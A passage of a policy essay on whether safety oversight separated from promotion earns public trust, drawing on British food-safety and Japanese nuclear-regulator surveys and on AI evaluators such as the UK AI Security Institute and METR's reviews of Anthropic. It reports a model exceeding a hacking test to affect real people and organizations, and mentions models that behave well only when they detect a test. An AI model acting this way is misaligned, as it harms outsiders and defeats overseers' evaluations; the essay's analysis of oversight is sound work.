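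The share of people concerned about BSE also fell, from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002, according to Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines*. The agency may have contributed, but the epidemic in cattle was fading, and concern about GM food fell too, from 43% to 36%.

Whether the trust lasted is less clear. Food Safety News' *Food Safety Less of a Concern in UK Now Than Decade Ago* (2012) reported that 81% of people were aware of the FSA and 64% trusted it to do its job. If the 64% refers only to people who had heard of the agency, trust had fallen by about 16 points in ten years. If it refers to everyone, and only people who had heard of the agency said they trusted it, then 79% of that group trusted it, almost the same as in 2002. The agency also moved its trust question from an annual survey to a quarterly one in 2008, according to Bryson Purdon Social Research, so the two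 results may not be comparable.

The Food Standards Agency's own surveys show that confidence in the agency declined gradually between late 2020 and early 2024, though it remained fairly high. Part of this decline, between late 2022 and mid-2023, coincided with a general fall in trust in government, according to its report *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*. Distrust of the rest of government could have spread to the agency, or the same events, such as sharply rising food prices, could have made people unhappy with both.

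Confidence in food itself has since risen. In a survey that ended in February 2025, 94% of people were confident that the food they bought was safe, the highest figure since the survey began in 2020, according to Food Safety News' *FSA reports rise in consumer food safety confidence* (2025). This is weak evidence that people would believe the FSA's next warning, because in 1999 most people felt safe eating while doubting the government's honesty about food.

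### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is attached to the environment ministry. On the day it opened, the NRA adopted a policy of working transparently to win back public trust.

The reform seems to have changed how the regulator behaved. *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020) reports that many people doubted at first that the new body would be effective, but that it has been tough about letting reactors restart. But in a survey from about 2019, reported by the industry association JAIF, only 17.6% said they would approve of restarting reactors that met the new safety standards, and 50.3% said the public had not yet accepted restarts. People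 can oppose a restart for reasons other than distrust of the regulator, such as having nowhere to put the waste.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和７年度原子力施設等防災対策等委託費（原子力規制委員会広報総合評価・分析）事業報告書* (2026) gives the results of a web survey in which 7,100 people said whether they trust the regulator as a source of information on nuclear power.

| Trust in the NRA as a source of information | Everyone | Had heard of it | Had not heard of it |
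|---|---|---|---|
| Trust it completely or to some extent | 38% | 50% | 22% |
| Neither trust nor distrust it | 47% | 37% | 60% |
| Distrust it somewhat or completely | 15% | 13% | 18% |

Without a similar figure for the old regulator, nobody can say how much trust the reform won back. But more than 13 years after the NRA opened, most people did not say they trusted it. People who trusted it tended to explain why with words such as "independent" and "expert." Those who distrusted it used words such as "government," "accident" and "lies," and some were evidently blaming it for a disaster that happened before it was created.

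The NRA has also become less well known. Between 70% and 80% of people knew of it soon after it opened, compared with 58% in the latest survey. The survey report recommends making the NRA better known to raise trust, because people who had heard of it trusted it more. But people who follow the news may be more likely both to know of a regulator and to trust one. Even if knowing about the NRA caused the whole difference in trust, raising awareness back to 80% would increase overall trust only from 38% to about 44%.

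### AI institutes in departments that promote AI

Neither Britain nor the United States has separated the two jobs for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, when it put more emphasis on crime and threats to national security. The institute is not a regulator and was not given the power to block a model. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose secretary of state, Liz Kendall, has promoted the government's AI adoption plan. The arrangement resembles the one at the old agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety.

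The institute has still published bad news, reporting on August 4, 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had misbehaved during a test of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 attempts it went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The report was awkward for the institute because it had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. It also came about two months after ministers issued a joint statement with Anthropic and other companies.

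The institute published this warning even though it belongs to a department that promotes AI. But the public would not see any warnings the institute withheld. An error by one company's model is also fairly easy for a government to disclose, and the case does not show what would happen if the institute concluded that the adoption plan itself was dangerous.

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is further from the ideal. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The department created the center in June 2025 by renaming and reorganizing the US AI Safety Institute. It made the center the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and told it to look for risks to national security, such as AI's help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also told the center to defend American technology against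 burdensome foreign regulation and to help the United States dominate international AI standards.

Promotion is therefore part of the center's job, as it was for the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commerce Department also promotes exports of American AI. The center's warnings could be unusually persuasive because they would go against its interest. People would not expect them from a body with this mandate, in an administration whose president has called AI fears a hoax. But the mandate also makes the center less likely to issue a warning, and it gives people a reason to doubt the center if it says a model is safe.

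### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviewers could fill part of the gap. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because Anthropic's training and safeguards were good. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

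Anthropic would have had trouble delivering this two-sided message about itself, because people could suspect a commercial motive whatever it said. METR also had access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and it told readers that these led its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or prevent its publication. Anthropic did neither, although the reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments. A veto can mislead the public even if each published review is honest. Suppose reviewers write equal numbers of favorable and critical reviews, and the company blocks half of the critical ones. Readers would then see two favorable reviews for every critical one. METR's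 review was critical enough to suggest that Anthropic did not use its veto this way, but as long as the veto exists, readers have to trust Anthropic not to do so with future reviews.

Anthropic changed the terms that month. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic had given up the right to veto what they published. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

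The first results under closer access appeared on November 5 and concerned AI that helps develop better AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. An outside reviewer is most useful in a case like this, when a company has to judge whether its models have crossed a threshold it set itself.

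METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Greater access gave the reviewers more evidence but left readers less able to check their reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence was also open to several interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

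Researchers could measure how much these terms matter by showing people METR's conclusions and telling each group something different about the review. One group would read that the company could have blocked it, a second that the company could only redact it, and a third that the company had no control over it. A fourth would read the same conclusions attributed to Anthropic.

METR is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in its access to their models. It relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture,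 while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, a company that wants an outside evaluation may have to either pay for it or rely on an evaluator funded by donations.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people he had lived with or dated.

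Anthropic announced the new terms a month after Gyges wrote, but they do not answer his main objections. METR still cannot make Anthropic do anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. These limits would be a serious weakness in a regulator, but they matter less for a body whose job is to warn, as long as it can publish what it has already found and people notice if it loses its access.

### Expertise, spillover and obscurity

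Separation can leave the expertise with the promoter. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, the commission's national laboratories and much of its technical staff went to the new energy agency, not to the regulator. The problem may be worse with AI, because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. The social ties that bother Gyges come partly from hiring people who know the subject. A reviewer without those ties might seem more honest but be easier to fool, for example by a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

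The public might accept this trade, because in the surveys described earlier, Americans doubted AI scientists' honesty more than their competence. A reviewer could therefore gain more trust by being independent than it lost by being less expert. But an inexpert reviewer that wrongly declared a model safe would be in the same position as the British ministers who vouched for the safety of beef. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help because a second group of outsiders, with fewer ties to the company, could rerun them.

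Distrust can also spread to a separate body, as the British and Japanese surveys suggest. METR could lose trust this way if people come to see it as part of the AI industry. Attacks on people who warn about AI could also reduce trust in it. For example, a critic could present its shared offices as evidence of coordination, as The Daily Wire did with the AI policy groups' shared funder.

A body that nobody has heard of cannot make a warning more credible. Awareness of the FSA had reached 85% a decade after it opened (Food Standards Agency, 2010), but everyone buys food, whereas few people have any direct contact with a nuclear regulator. In focus groups for the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in December 2025, participants generally recognized its name but seldom knew what it did. The next month, the NRA held a meeting about a power company that had understated the earthquake risk at one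 of its plants. The video of that meeting was the NRA's most popular of the year on YouTube, but it had only 4,740 views.
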